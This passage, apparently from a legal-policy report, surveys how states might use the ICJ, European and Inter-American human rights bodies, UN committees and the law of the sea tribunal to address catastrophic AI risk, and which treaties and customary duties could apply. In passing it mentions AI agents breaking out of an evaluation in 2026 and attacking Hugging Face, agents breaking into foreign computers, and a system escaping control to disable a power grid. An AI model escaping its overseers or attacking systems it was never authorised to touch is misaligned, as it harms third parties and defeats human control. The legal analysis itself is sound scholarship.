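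The Court's reasoning on causation also contains a tension. In one passage it described the wrongful act as conduct "causing significant harm to the climate system" in breach of a state's obligations, but soon afterwards it wrote that responsibility does not require harm. A respondent could use the first passage to argue that nobody can sue before damage has occurred. The second passage is probably the better guide, because it directly addresses the role of causation and fits the earlier statement that the duty of prevention applies before any harm. The first can be read as a description of climate change, where the harm already exists, though the Court could have said so explicitly.

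The opinion's brevity is a more serious weakness in the part on obligations *erga omnes*, which takes up five of its 457 paragraphs. The judges moved quickly from a common interest in the atmosphere to every state's right to invoke a breach. The two cases they cited on that right, *Belgium v. Senegal* and *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, both concerned treaties, so standing under customary law alone remains untested. The judges also wrote that a non-injured state may "pursue a claim", but did not specify that it may do so in court.

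A future claimant would have to argue that the reasons the Court gave in 2022 for letting The Gambia sue also apply to customary international law, and it would probably win that argument.

The judges' unanimity does not settle the point either. They voted only on the operative clause, which covers the duty of prevention, due diligence and the consequences of a breach. The holding on obligations *erga omnes* appears only in the reasoning. Judge Xue, who had voted against The Gambia's standing in 2022, could therefore support the whole operative clause without accepting that every state may sue.

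### The General Assembly's vote in 2026

The General Assembly usually adopts a resolution in support of an opinion it has requested, according to ICLRC's *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 80/263*, an analysis from a Russian research centre. Vanuatu led the negotiations on the climate resolution from February to May 2026. The Assembly adopted it on 20 May as resolution 80/263, by 141 votes to 8 with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against.

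The voting record in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026) shows that China, Japan, the United Kingdom and every member of the European Union except Czechia voted in favour. Czechia abstained, as did India, Nigeria, South Africa and The Gambia, while Myanmar voted in favour.

In the resolution, the Assembly welcomed the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and called on all states to comply with the obligations the Court had identified. The Court had said that a state would not necessarily cease to exist if it lost one of its constituent elements, such as its territory. The Assembly gave low-lying island states a firmer assurance by affirming the continuity of statehood in the face of sea-level rise.

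The practical follow-up is modest. In the session that opens in September 2027, the Secretary-General is to report on ways to advance compliance, and the Assembly will return to the subject in the following session. Earlier drafts had proposed an international register of climate damage and possibly a new mechanism for reparation claims, but negotiators dropped both. ICLRC thinks the changes were needed to win over developed states, particularly in Europe. The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* adds that the largest emitters routinely oppose any mechanism that could make them pay reparations.

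Climate Rights International (2026) criticised the limits on the Secretary-General's report, which must not imply "any determination of responsibility". Vanuatu presented this restraint as a virtue, and its representative told the Assembly that the resolution "does not assign responsibility to any state", according to a United Nations transcript. Shetye, Campos and Schnakenberg, of the campaign group World's Youth for Climate Justice, defended the rejection of an amendment, arguing that reopening the text could have weakened it further. They were probably right about that risk, but a government that has suffered climate damage still has no new forum for its claim.

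The United States opposed giving the opinion legal or operational weight. Its representative objected that the resolution "improperly treats the Court's opinion as irrefutably authoritative", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. She added that UN members disagreed about the Court's conclusions, and that such an expansive rule would interfere with each state's right to manage its energy policy.

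She was correct that the opinion is not binding, but the duty to prevent cross-border harm is, and the United States itself relied on an early version of it in *Trail Smelter*. The US objection does more damage politically. In 2023, states let the request for an opinion on a general question pass without a vote. Three years later, after seeing the Court's answer, several of the world's largest oil producers openly opposed the follow-up.

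### Use in court

According to To Vima, the opinion had begun to influence climate litigation by the time of that vote. The European Court of Human Rights drew on it in October 2025 in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, a case about licences to look for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. The court held that before allowing extraction, a state must assess its climate effects, including emissions from burning the fuel abroad. The ICJ had also mentioned the downstream effects of individual projects. The European court still found that Norway had not violated the Convention.

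A court that already has a case before it does not need anyone's consent to adopt the ICJ's account of due diligence when it interprets its own law. The law of the sea chamber used the Chagos opinion in much the same way.

The opinion supports a state's arguments on standing and breach if it sues another state over climate change, but it does not give any court jurisdiction over the claim. A small island state may now have a good legal case against a large emitter and still have no court that can hear it. Under the Framework Convention's disputes clause, which the Paris Agreement adopts, going to the ICJ or to arbitration is compulsory only between states that have declared that they accept that procedure, and very few have. A claim under customary law would need some other form of consent.

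## Routes through human rights bodies and the law of the sea tribunal

Council of Europe members have already consented to be sued by one another, consent that is often missing at the ICJ. Two regional human rights courts and the law of the sea tribunal also give advisory opinions to applicants who could never win a vote in the General Assembly. But each body covers only certain states or subjects, and most cannot deal with AI risk in the countries where it matters most.

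### State complaints in Strasbourg

Under Article 33 of the European Convention on Human Rights, any party may refer to the Strasbourg court "any alleged breach" by another party. The article does not mention victims.

The reasoning behind this goes back to a case from South Tyrol, a largely German-speaking part of northern Italy. In August 1956 an Italian customs officer died there after a quarrel with some young men from a mountain village. Italian courts convicted six of them of murder, and Austria complained in 1960 that the trial had been unfair and discriminatory. The complaint went to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined cases before the Court did.

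Italy objected that Austria had joined the Convention only in September 1958, after the trial and the first appeal, so Italy had owed Austria nothing at the time. The Commission rejected this in January 1961. It held that the parties had taken on objective obligations to protect individuals, rather than exchanging reciprocal rights, and had agreed to guarantee those obligations collectively. A state that complains is therefore raising a matter of the "public order of Europe" rather than enforcing its own rights, and it can do so whether or not the victims are its nationals or the breach affects its interests. Austria could complain even about events that took place before it was a party.

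Five years later, the ICJ held that Ethiopia and Liberia had no right to complain about apartheid in South West Africa. The Commission had a much easier task, because Article 33 (then Article 24) expressly allows any party to bring a case. Austria won on this point but lost on the merits. According to a Council of Europe resolution, the case never went on to the Court.

### Challenging a law before it hurts anyone

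In 1971 Ireland complained about internment without trial and the ill-treatment of detainees in Northern Ireland. The European Court of Human Rights (1978) confirmed that a state need not show any interest of its own. Individuals generally cannot challenge a law in the abstract, but the court held that a state may, because a breach can result from "the mere existence of a law" that introduces, directs or authorises measures incompatible with the Convention.

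The judges added two limits. The text of the law must make the breach immediately apparent; otherwise, they must look at how the authorities apply it. And the absence of a law expressly prohibiting a violation is not enough to establish a breach, since a prohibition is not the only way to protect people's rights. Ireland's challenge to the legislation failed because the law in Northern Ireland had never authorised ill-treatment and forbade it. But Ireland won on the facts, as the judges found two practices of inhuman treatment.

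Under the second limit, the lack of a law on advanced AI does not by itself prove a breach, but a state can still break the Convention if its measures as a whole leave people without adequate protection. The Court has since developed the duty to regulate dangerous activities, and in 2024 it found against Switzerland largely because of gaps in the Swiss rules on emissions, including the lack of a carbon budget. A claimant who complains that a state has no AI law would have to show that its other measures, such as product safety rules or agreements with developers, did not fill the gap.

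States still use Article 33 to challenge legislation. The European Court of Human Rights' undated list *Inter-State applications* includes a pending case that Ireland brought against the United Kingdom in 2024. The case concerns a British law that offered conditional immunity for crimes committed during the Northern Ireland conflict.

### Territory and domestic remedies

A party to the Convention owes its duties to people within its jurisdiction, which usually means people on its territory or in an area abroad that it effectively controls. This is why the young Portuguese applicants in *Duarte Agostinho* could not sue 32 foreign states. A government has the same problem if it complains about danger to its own population, so Portugal could not base a case against Germany on the risk to people in Lisbon.

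Portugal could, however, complain that Germany was failing to protect people in Germany. Portugal would need no link to the victims, and a worldwide disaster threatens the respondent's population as much as anybody else's. So the territorial limit is a much smaller obstacle for a claimant state than it was for the six applicants. The lawsuit would be odd, since the German government would be telling the judges that the people Portugal wanted to protect were safe. But it follows fairly directly from the Austrian case, in which Austria complained about Italy's treatment of people under Italian jurisdiction.

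The other condition is that victims must first have tried the remedies available in the respondent's own courts. Austria argued in 1960 that this rule could not apply to complaints brought by states. The Commission disagreed, reasoning that the respondent should have a chance to put things right itself, whoever complains. But it accepted an exception for complaints that challenge legislation or an administrative practice and do not depend on a particular person's injury. An administrative practice consists of repeated violations that the authorities tolerate.

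The European Court of Human Rights applied these rules in a 2022 decision on complaints by Ukraine and the Netherlands against Russia. The court's summary, *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia (dec.)* (2023), explains that the exception for practices exists because remedies would clearly be ineffective if the authorities' own inaction allowed the violations to recur. The judges admitted Ukraine's complaint about the abduction of three groups of children as an alleged practice, but not as a set of individual violations, because nobody had used the Russian remedies.

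The Dutch complaint concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people aboard. The judges treated the downing as a single act rather than a practice, so the rule on remedies applied. The complaint was still admissible because Russia had issued a blanket denial and could not show that it offered the relatives any effective remedy. The Netherlands had also waited six years to apply, although the time limit was then six months (it is now four). The judges accepted the delay because establishing who fired the missile and who controlled the area had required a long investigation. That flexibility would help after an AI incident whose cause was unclear.

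A complaint about weak AI regulation does not fit neatly into either category, because it does not concern a single act like the MH17 attack, and a danger that has not yet harmed anyone is hardly a series of repeated violations. The claimant would do best to challenge the respondent's legal framework itself. Otherwise the respondent would object, as Portugal successfully did, that nobody had gone to its courts first.

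### Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia

The European Court of Human Rights gave its main judgment on 9 July 2025. According to its *Q&A* (2025), the Court found Russia responsible for the downing of MH17 and for widespread abuses in Ukraine over more than eight years, including summary executions, torture and the transfer of children to Russia. Twenty-six other states intervened, all in support of holding Russia accountable.

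Russia had stopped taking part in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), so the European Court of Human Rights relied on reports by international monitors and on findings about the crash by investigators and a Dutch criminal court. According to the headnote, the judges also drew inferences from the limited access given to independent monitors. The ICJ later did something similar with Myanmar. This matters for AI because governments and companies would hold most of the evidence about how dangerous a system was.

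The first of the four applications was filed in 2014, and the main judgment came eleven years later, but the court's registry said the later applications had been handled exceptionally swiftly. The judges postponed their decision on compensation, and Russia, which ceased to be a party in September 2022, had already announced that it would not pay. The Court plans to complete the Ukraine–Russia cases by the end of 2028, according to Ukrinform's *ECHR plans to complete Ukraine-Russia interstate cases by end of 2028*.

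Ukraine and the Netherlands had their own interests at stake, since 196 of the people killed on MH17 were Dutch. The complaint that Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought in 1967 against the military regime in Greece is a better example of a disinterested one. The Commission found that the regime had tortured prisoners. Greece left the Council of Europe and the Convention, and returned only after the regime fell in 1974. The complaint did not make the regime comply, but it isolated the regime and gave later accounts of the period an authoritative record of torture.

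The Strasbourg court's remedies are also milder than those the ICJ ordered for the Rohingya. In 1978 the court held that it could not direct the United Kingdom to prosecute the officers responsible for the ill-treatment. In the Swiss climate case it let Switzerland choose its measures, under the supervision of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments.

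A complaint about AI risk would fit Article 33 of the European Convention on Human Rights fairly well if the right to life and the other Convention rights require states to control that risk. Member states could bring one against the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but not against the United States or China.

### State complaints to UN committees

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the UN's main treaty on rights such as life, liberty and free expression. The Human Rights Committee, a body of eighteen independent experts, monitors it. Under Article 41, a state may complain to the committee that another state is not fulfilling its obligations, but only if both have declared that they accept the procedure. About fifty states have done so.

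The United States is one of them. It accepted Article 41 when it ratified the Covenant in 1992, although it has never let individuals complain to the committee. The United Kingdom has also accepted Article 41. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. A state that has made its own declaration can therefore bring a formal complaint against the United States, which hosts most of the leading AI developers. It cannot do so in Strasbourg and probably cannot at the ICJ.

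But the complaint cannot produce a binding decision. The complaining state must first write to the other government and wait six months. The committee can take up the matter only after domestic remedies have been exhausted, unless they take unreasonably long. It then meets in private and offers to help the two governments reach a friendly settlement. If they do not, it reports the facts and attaches each side's submissions, without deciding whether there was a violation. A conciliation commission can follow if both states agree to one, but its views do not bind them either.

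No state used the procedure in its first 45 years, from 1979 to 2024. This is not surprising, since a complaint would harm a government's diplomatic relations about as much as a lawsuit would, and it cannot end in a ruling. Governments can also criticise each other's records at the UN Human Rights Council without having to prove anything.

The convention against racial discrimination has a stronger version of the procedure. All parties are automatically subject to it, and conciliation can go ahead even if the respondent refuses to cooperate. No party used this version either until 2018, when the monitoring committee received three complaints within two months. Qatar complained about Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had expelled Qataris during a political dispute, and Palestine complained about Israel.

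The committee interpreted its powers generously. It did not require the exhaustion of domestic remedies where a complaint concerned a generalised policy or practice. It also let Palestine's complaint proceed although Israel denied that the two had any treaty relationship. The committee had earlier let Qatar's complaint against the Emirates continue, but Qatar lost its ICJ case over the same expulsions in 2021 because the judges held that the convention does not cover differences of treatment based on current nationality.

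None of these complaints produced a quick remedy. Qatar's lapsed after the Gulf states made peace in January 2021. Israel did not take part in the conciliation over Palestine's complaint, and the commission reported only in 2024, six years after Palestine filed it. All three complaints came from governments directly involved in the dispute, so while they show that the committees are willing to hear states, they are not evidence that uninvolved governments are eager to complain.

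The racial discrimination convention is too narrow for AI. The Covenant would fit better because it protects the right to life, and a complaint against the United States is legally possible. The claimant would have to rely on the danger to people in the United States, because the Covenant requires each state to protect individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Such a complaint might force the American government to explain its AI policy to independent experts, but could not force the government to change anything.

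### The Inter-American Court

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in Costa Rica, has the most accessible advisory procedure of any of these courts. Under Article 64 of the American Convention on Human Rights, any member state of the Organization of American States (OAS) may ask it to interpret that convention or other treaties that protect human rights in the Americas. The state doesn't need anyone else's vote and doesn't have to be a party to the convention. OAS organs may also ask for opinions within their own fields.

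In January 2023 Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights what states must do about the climate emergency. The court issued its advisory opinion, OC-32/25, in July 2025, about three weeks before the ICJ's opinion on climate change. It recognised a right to a healthy climate and required states to act with enhanced due diligence, which includes using the best available science and regulating and supervising companies.

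A divided court also held that the ban on human conduct that irreversibly harms the vital balance of ecosystems is a peremptory norm, meaning a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. The ICJ did not say anything comparable. The court was writing about the natural conditions that life depends on, though someone worried about AI could argue that losing control of a powerful system would be just as irreversible. A peremptory norm also needs acceptance by the international community as a whole, and it is doubtful whether states have accepted even the environmental version.

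An older case is a better guide to how the United States would react. In 1997 Mexico, concerned about Mexicans on death row in several American states, asked the court about the right of arrested foreigners to contact their consulate. The United States objected that this was a lawsuit disguised as a request for advice. The court answered anyway in 1999, and held that executing someone after a breach of this right is an arbitrary deprivation of life. The United States, like Britain in the Chagos case, had not agreed to a lawsuit.

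The United States has not ratified the American Convention. The court considers the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man (1948) a source of obligations for every OAS member, but the United States disputes that the Declaration binds it. In 2022 Mexico also used the procedure to request an opinion on the human rights effects of private firearms companies, after years of complaining about guns smuggled across its border with the United States. The firearms problem resembles the AI problem more closely than climate change does, because in both a few companies in one country make products that can be dangerous in another.

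A question about AI would fit very well here, and a single small government could submit it. The opinion would directly concern only the Americas, but that includes the United States and Canada.

### A treaty made to ask a question

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in Hamburg, gave its advisory opinion on climate change in May 2024. The request took an unusual route, through a commission created by treaty. On 31 October 2021, just before the UN climate summit in Glasgow, the prime ministers of Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu signed an agreement setting up the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law. The agreement authorised the commission to request advisory opinions from the tribunal. Other island states joined, and in December 2022 the commission asked what parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea must do about climate change.

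The tribunal unanimously agreed to answer. It held that greenhouse gas emissions from human activity are pollution of the marine environment, because they put carbon dioxide and heat into the sea. States must therefore take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control this pollution. This is a duty of due diligence, and the tribunal called the standard "stringent" because the risk of serious and irreversible harm is high. It also held that complying with the Paris Agreement does not by itself satisfy this duty.

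Whether the full tribunal should give advisory opinions is more contentious. The Convention expressly provides for them only from the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber. The judges adopted rules that also let the full tribunal give them when an agreement related to the Convention's purposes provides for requests. In 2015 they justified this by a clause in the tribunal's Statute that gives it jurisdiction over "all matters specifically provided for" in other agreements. China objected in the 2015 and 2024 proceedings that states had never consented to this. The Statute's wording supports the tribunal's reading, but China has a point that a court should be careful about enlarging its own powers. The full tribunal has now given two advisory opinions, so a request is unlikely to fail on this ground.

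The chamber's 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining is closer to AI in one respect, because it concerned states that sponsor private companies to mine the international seabed. The chamber held that a sponsoring state must adopt laws and administrative measures reasonably suited to making the company comply. A state that has done so is not liable merely because the company causes damage.

Two small governments worried about AI could use the island states' method to bring a question to the law of the sea tribunal, and could draft the necessary treaty in a few weeks. The question would have to concern the sea, which might cover autonomous ships or an AI-enabled attack on undersea cables, but not catastrophic AI risk in general. They could not use this method to reach the ICJ, because the UN Charter determines who may request an advisory opinion there.

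### The African and European courts

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights can give advisory opinions on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and other relevant human rights instruments. African Union members, its organs and any African organisation that the Union recognises may request one. The last category gives campaigners an unusual but narrow route to the court. In 2017 the court rejected a request from the Nigerian group SERAP because its observer status with the African human rights commission did not amount to recognition by the Union.

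The Pan African Lawyers Union does have that recognition. In May 2025, working with several climate and environmental groups, it asked the court what African states must do about climate change, and the request is still pending. A similar question about AI would be admissible if it concerned Charter rights, such as the right to life. But the largest AI developers are outside Africa, so the court could say more about how African governments should protect their people than about how to control the developers.

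The European Court of Human Rights has much weaker advisory powers. Under Article 47 of the Convention, the Committee of Ministers may ask the court for an opinion, but not about the content or scope of the rights or anything that might come up in a later case, which excludes almost every interesting question. The court's first opinion under this procedure, in 2008, was about the list of candidates to become its judges.

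Protocol No. 16, in force since 2018, lets the highest courts of participating states ask the European Court of Human Rights about the Convention rights themselves. They can ask only in a case already before them, and the answer is not binding. A government or campaign group therefore cannot use the protocol to raise a question about AI on its own initiative. But if a case about AI regulation reached one of these courts, its judges could ask what the Convention requires before deciding it. No one would first have to qualify as a victim before the European Court.

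## Which international obligations AI risk could breach

In a lawsuit, the claimant has to name an obligation that the respondent already has, and in an advisory opinion the court describes existing law, so judges cannot create a new duty to control AI. No treaty expressly requires states to prevent an AI catastrophe, so the obligation has to come from rules made for other purposes. Those rules must also require governments to control private companies, because private companies build the most advanced systems. A claimant that has suffered no harm needs an obligation that the respondent owes to all states, or at least to all parties to a treaty.

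### Dangerous activities on a state's territory

The customary duty to prevent harm across borders, which the ICJ applied to the climate in 2025, developed partly from disputes about private business. In *Trail Smelter*, a mining company owned the smelter, and the arbitrators told Canada to ensure that the company's conduct complied with Canada's obligations.

An older arbitration resembles the AI problem more closely. During the American Civil War, private British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, which attacked the North's merchant ships. The United States accused Britain of failing to exercise due diligence. Britain replied that due diligence meant only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. In 1872 the arbitrators objected that Britain was overlooking its obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. The arbitrators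 were applying special rules for neutral states in wartime, but in other cases too, a government can hardly defend itself by saying that its own law gave it no power over the company.

The *Corfu Channel* case adds that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The ICJ did not establish who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. In *Handle with Care*, Coco and Dias (2024) apply this rule to AI and argue that it is enough if the government should have known. They think a state may be responsible when companies on its territory use AI systems in situations the systems were not trained for, since AI is known to fail in such situations. That stretches the rule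 somewhat, because knowing that a technology is unreliable is not quite the same as knowing about a minefield. The rule would fit better if a government learned that a developer's AI agents were breaking into foreign computers and did nothing.

### The 2001 prevention articles

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) give the most detailed account of the duty to prevent. They are separate from the Commission's articles on state responsibility, finished the same year, and are not binding in themselves. The Commission's official record, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (last updated in 2015), lists no treaty based on them, so a claimant would have to use them as evidence of customary international law.

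Under these articles, the host state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm in other states, or at least to minimise the risk. It must require operators to get its permission for any activity that carries such a risk, and base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. Activities already under way also need permission, and an operator that plans a major change, such as the large-scale use of new technology, needs permission again. If an operator breaks the terms, the state may have to withdraw its permission. Where private companies carry out the activity, the state only has to set up an appropriate regulatory framework and apply it. For AI, this would amount to a licensing system for the most dangerous development work, although other states could not veto that work.

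The definition of risk covers both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which makes it unusually helpful to anyone worried about catastrophes. The Commission had in mind what it calls ultrahazardous activities, which rarely go wrong but have grave results when they do. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, used nearly the same definition in a resolution on the environment beyond national borders. Neither text gives a minimum probability.

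Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause harm, which makes the Commission's test hard to apply. The test is objective and depends on what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, but such observers disagree about AI. A state does not bear the risk of consequences that nobody could foresee. However, it must keep looking for activities that involve a risk and follow scientific developments, so a government that never investigated the danger would have a poor excuse for failing to foresee it.

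### Physical consequences

The prevention articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. The Commission wanted to keep the subject manageable by leaving out, for example, the effects of one country's monetary policy on another. It also wrote that the harm must result from a physical quality of the activity itself. In its example, the articles may cover the danger that a weapons stockpile will explode by accident, but not the danger that someone will use the weapons in a war.

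A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen resembles stockpiled weapons that are later used in a war, because another person's decision comes between the activity and the harm. A system that escapes its developers' control and disables a foreign power grid is more like an accidental explosion of the stockpile. Even then, the respondent could argue that the danger comes from the software's behaviour and not from any physical property of the data centre. The resulting deaths would be physical harm, but the Commission's commentary also requires the harm to flow from a physical quality of the activity.

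Coco and Dias argue that this limit applies to the articles but not to the underlying custom. The Commission's special rapporteur on the subject denied that anyone had meant to confine it to ecological questions, and early disputes about the duty concerned weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. They also find that states have recognised some non-physical harm, such as lost revenue, anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. These examples support their argument less than the history does, since the anxiety and relocation stem from a physical danger. But the Commission did say that it was limiting the scope for convenience, and its definition of harm covers people and property as well as the environment.

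However, the ICJ's statements of the duty are mostly about the environment. A report of the Institut de Droit International (2023) quotes the 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, which says states must ensure that activities under their control "respect the environment of other States". The 2025 opinion was also about environmental harm. A cautious judge could conclude that states have accepted the duty for pollution and similar dangers but not for software. That would be a strange result, because a state would have to prevent a factory from poisoning its neighbours' rivers but would have no duty to prevent a laboratory from releasing a system that might harm their people.

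### The dispute over cyberspace

Governments have already argued about a similar extension of due diligence to cyberspace. Jack Kenny, of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, maintains that due diligence always belongs to a specific rule and is not a general source of obligations for every activity. He adds that states at the UN have agreed to treat it as a voluntary norm in cyberspace, and that state practice is too limited to establish a customary rule.

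Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have described due diligence as a voluntary norm, according to *Due diligence*, an online guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The UK government reasons that states would not call the norm non-binding if customary international law already required it. Coco and Dias note that France, Finland and the Netherlands have instead referred to due diligence as an obligation. The CCDCOE guide also treats it as existing law, but acknowledges the controversy.

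Kenny is right that nobody can derive a rule about AI from the words "due diligence" alone. But the duty to prevent transboundary harm is a specific rule, so a claimant can accept his main point and still argue that the rule covers AI. Some of the reasons for caution about cyberspace apply less to advanced AI. Israel pointed out in 2020 that in environmental law the state usually controls or oversees the harmful activity, as with a power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private. Hackers can route an attack through thousands of computers in a country without its government knowing. But the largest AI training runs take place in the data centres of a few well-known companies, and a government can regulate those data centres much as it regulates power plants.

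The dispute still weakens claimants' position, because any respondent would describe AI as a digital technology and cite these statements as evidence that states have refused to be bound. A claimant would do best to rely on the physical harm that AI might cause and say as little as possible about cyberspace.

It is also uncertain whether states owe the duty of prevention to all (*erga omnes*) where AI is concerned. *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) reports that scholars see the climate opinion as the ICJ's first acknowledgement that any state may invoke a breach of an *erga omnes* obligation. But that status rested on a common interest in shared parts of the environment such as the atmosphere, and harm from a runaway AI system would not have to travel through the atmosphere. States surely have as strong a common interest in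 their populations' survival, but no court has yet said that this makes the duty of prevention owed to all.

### The right to life

Human rights law avoids the problem of physical consequences, because it does not matter how a threat to life arises. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life. Under the Human Rights Committee's interpretation in General Comment No. 36, published in 2019, states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including threats from private companies. They must also make sure that activities on their territory are consistent with the right to life of people abroad, if the effect on those people is direct and reasonably foreseeable, and must try to stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading, including to private groups. General comments are not binding, but they show how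 the Committee is likely to approach a complaint.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction. They combine this right with the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage just because the science is uncertain. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law that now covers any existential risk. They describe a strong form of the principle, which would require developers to understand a system's dangers before selling it, since developers have most of the information. They also describe a weaker form, which only permits governments to regulate under uncertainty, for instance by protecting them from challenges under trade law.

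Their claim about precaution goes further than the sources. General Comment 36 endorses a precautionary approach to environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development, but does not extend it to technology in general. A claimant may not need the wider principle, though. As Völkerrechtsblog notes, the ICJ agreed in 2025 that precaution is an integral part of due diligence under the duty to prevent environmental harm. The due diligence that the right to life requires could naturally be read to include precaution too.

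The case law on future threats to life is less encouraging than Druzin and colleagues suggest. They cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait Islanders within 10 to 15 years. The Committee found that Australia had violated other rights, but not the right to life. Druzin and colleagues also rely on European judgments about dangerous activities, including a rubbish tip and a reservoir. The court heard those cases after the tip had exploded and killed 39 people, and after water from the reservoir had flooded people's homes. In cases about protecting a particular person from criminals, the European court asks whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to their life. A worldwide danger of unknown probability would not pass that test, so a claimant would have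 to persuade the judges to treat AI as a dangerous industry instead.

Others think that regulating AI for extinction risk would be a mistake. McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that regulation would sacrifice sure benefits to avoid a danger on which there is no consensus, and should wait until regulators know more. Castro and McLaughlin warn that precaution would hold back innovation and economic growth. Druzin and colleagues reply that such writers draw on Cass Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle, but that Sunstein himself accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

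These policy objections also matter legally because due diligence requires only reasonable measures. They are fairly strong against a ban on training new models, which could cost a great deal, but much weaker against a requirement to assess the dangers first. If regulators need to know more before acting, an assessment is one way to learn it.

Human rights treaties do not bind companies directly. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights, but compliance is voluntary. The state's own duty to regulate companies mostly makes up for this. Of the obligations AI risk could breach, those arising from the right to life are also the ones a state most clearly owes to other states in common. The Human Rights Committee wrote in 2004 that every party to the Covenant has a legal interest in every other party's compliance, and the ICJ had already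 mentioned the basic rights of the human person as a source of such common obligations in *Barcelona Traction*.

A claim against the United States under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights would be weakest on territorial scope, because the United States has long denied that the Covenant protects people outside its borders. China is not a party to the Covenant, so a claim against it would have to rely on the customary right to life, which Druzin and colleagues consider binding on every state.

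### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 partly covers the risk that AI will be used to make biological weapons. Nearly every country is a party, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Article I forbids them ever to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or equipment designed to use them as weapons. A government that used AI to design a pathogen for war would violate Article I, just as it would if it did the work in an ordinary laboratory.

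The harder case is a private company whose model gives a customer instructions for making a weapon. Article III forbids parties to transfer agents, weapons or equipment to "any recipient whatsoever", but instructions are not obviously any of these. It also forbids them to help states or international organisations make such weapons, but this wording does not cover helping a terrorist. The company's conduct also would not normally count as the state's own.

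Article IV is more useful because it concerns private conduct. Each party must take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development and production of these weapons on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. One could argue that controls on AI models have become necessary now that several developers cannot rule out that their models would help novices build such weapons. This argument works if a customer builds the weapon in the developer's own country. If the customer builds it abroad, the wording of Article IV seems to put the duty to stop it on the state where it is built. This gap is large because a developer can have customers in a hundred countries.

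UN Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to refrain from supporting private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to have domestic controls against the spread of these weapons. But the resolution applies only to technology already covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement, or by a national control list. A government could therefore keep most AI models outside these controls by leaving them off its list.

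The parties almost certainly share an interest in the Convention, and they state in its preamble that they act "for the sake of all mankind". Its drafters were thinking of laboratories and arsenals, which limits its use as a basis for a claim about AI. It does not cover a loss of control that does not involve biological weapons.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the only one of these rules that states wrote for AI. The Council adopted it in May 2024, and Druzin and colleagues call it the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. States outside Europe can also join. Parties must keep the whole life cycle of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 16 they must have measures to identify, assess, prevent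 and mitigate risks, and must assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban.

The convention's exceptions remove much of its value to a claimant. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exclusion would often cover a training run. A claimant would have to argue that the tests themselves are dangerous, which became easier after AI agents broke out of an evaluation in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face.

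Druzin and colleagues note that the convention does not specifically address extinction risk and that its drafters deliberately kept the principles very general. This makes it difficult to say that a particular government has done too little, though general wording is not necessarily bad for claimants, since judges can interpret it. Because the treaty's purpose is to protect human rights, its parties probably share a common interest in it. The greater problem is its limited reach. The United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified, so it is not bound to carry out the treaty, and China took no part in the negotiations.

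### Breaking a duty to prevent before anything happens

All these are duties of prevention, and a claim over catastrophic AI risk is worth bringing only before the catastrophe. The most important precedent against such a claim is *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). In July 1995, during the Bosnian war, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica. The ICJ found that Serbia had not committed this genocide but had violated its duty to prevent it, because it had strong influence over the forces responsible and had done nothing.

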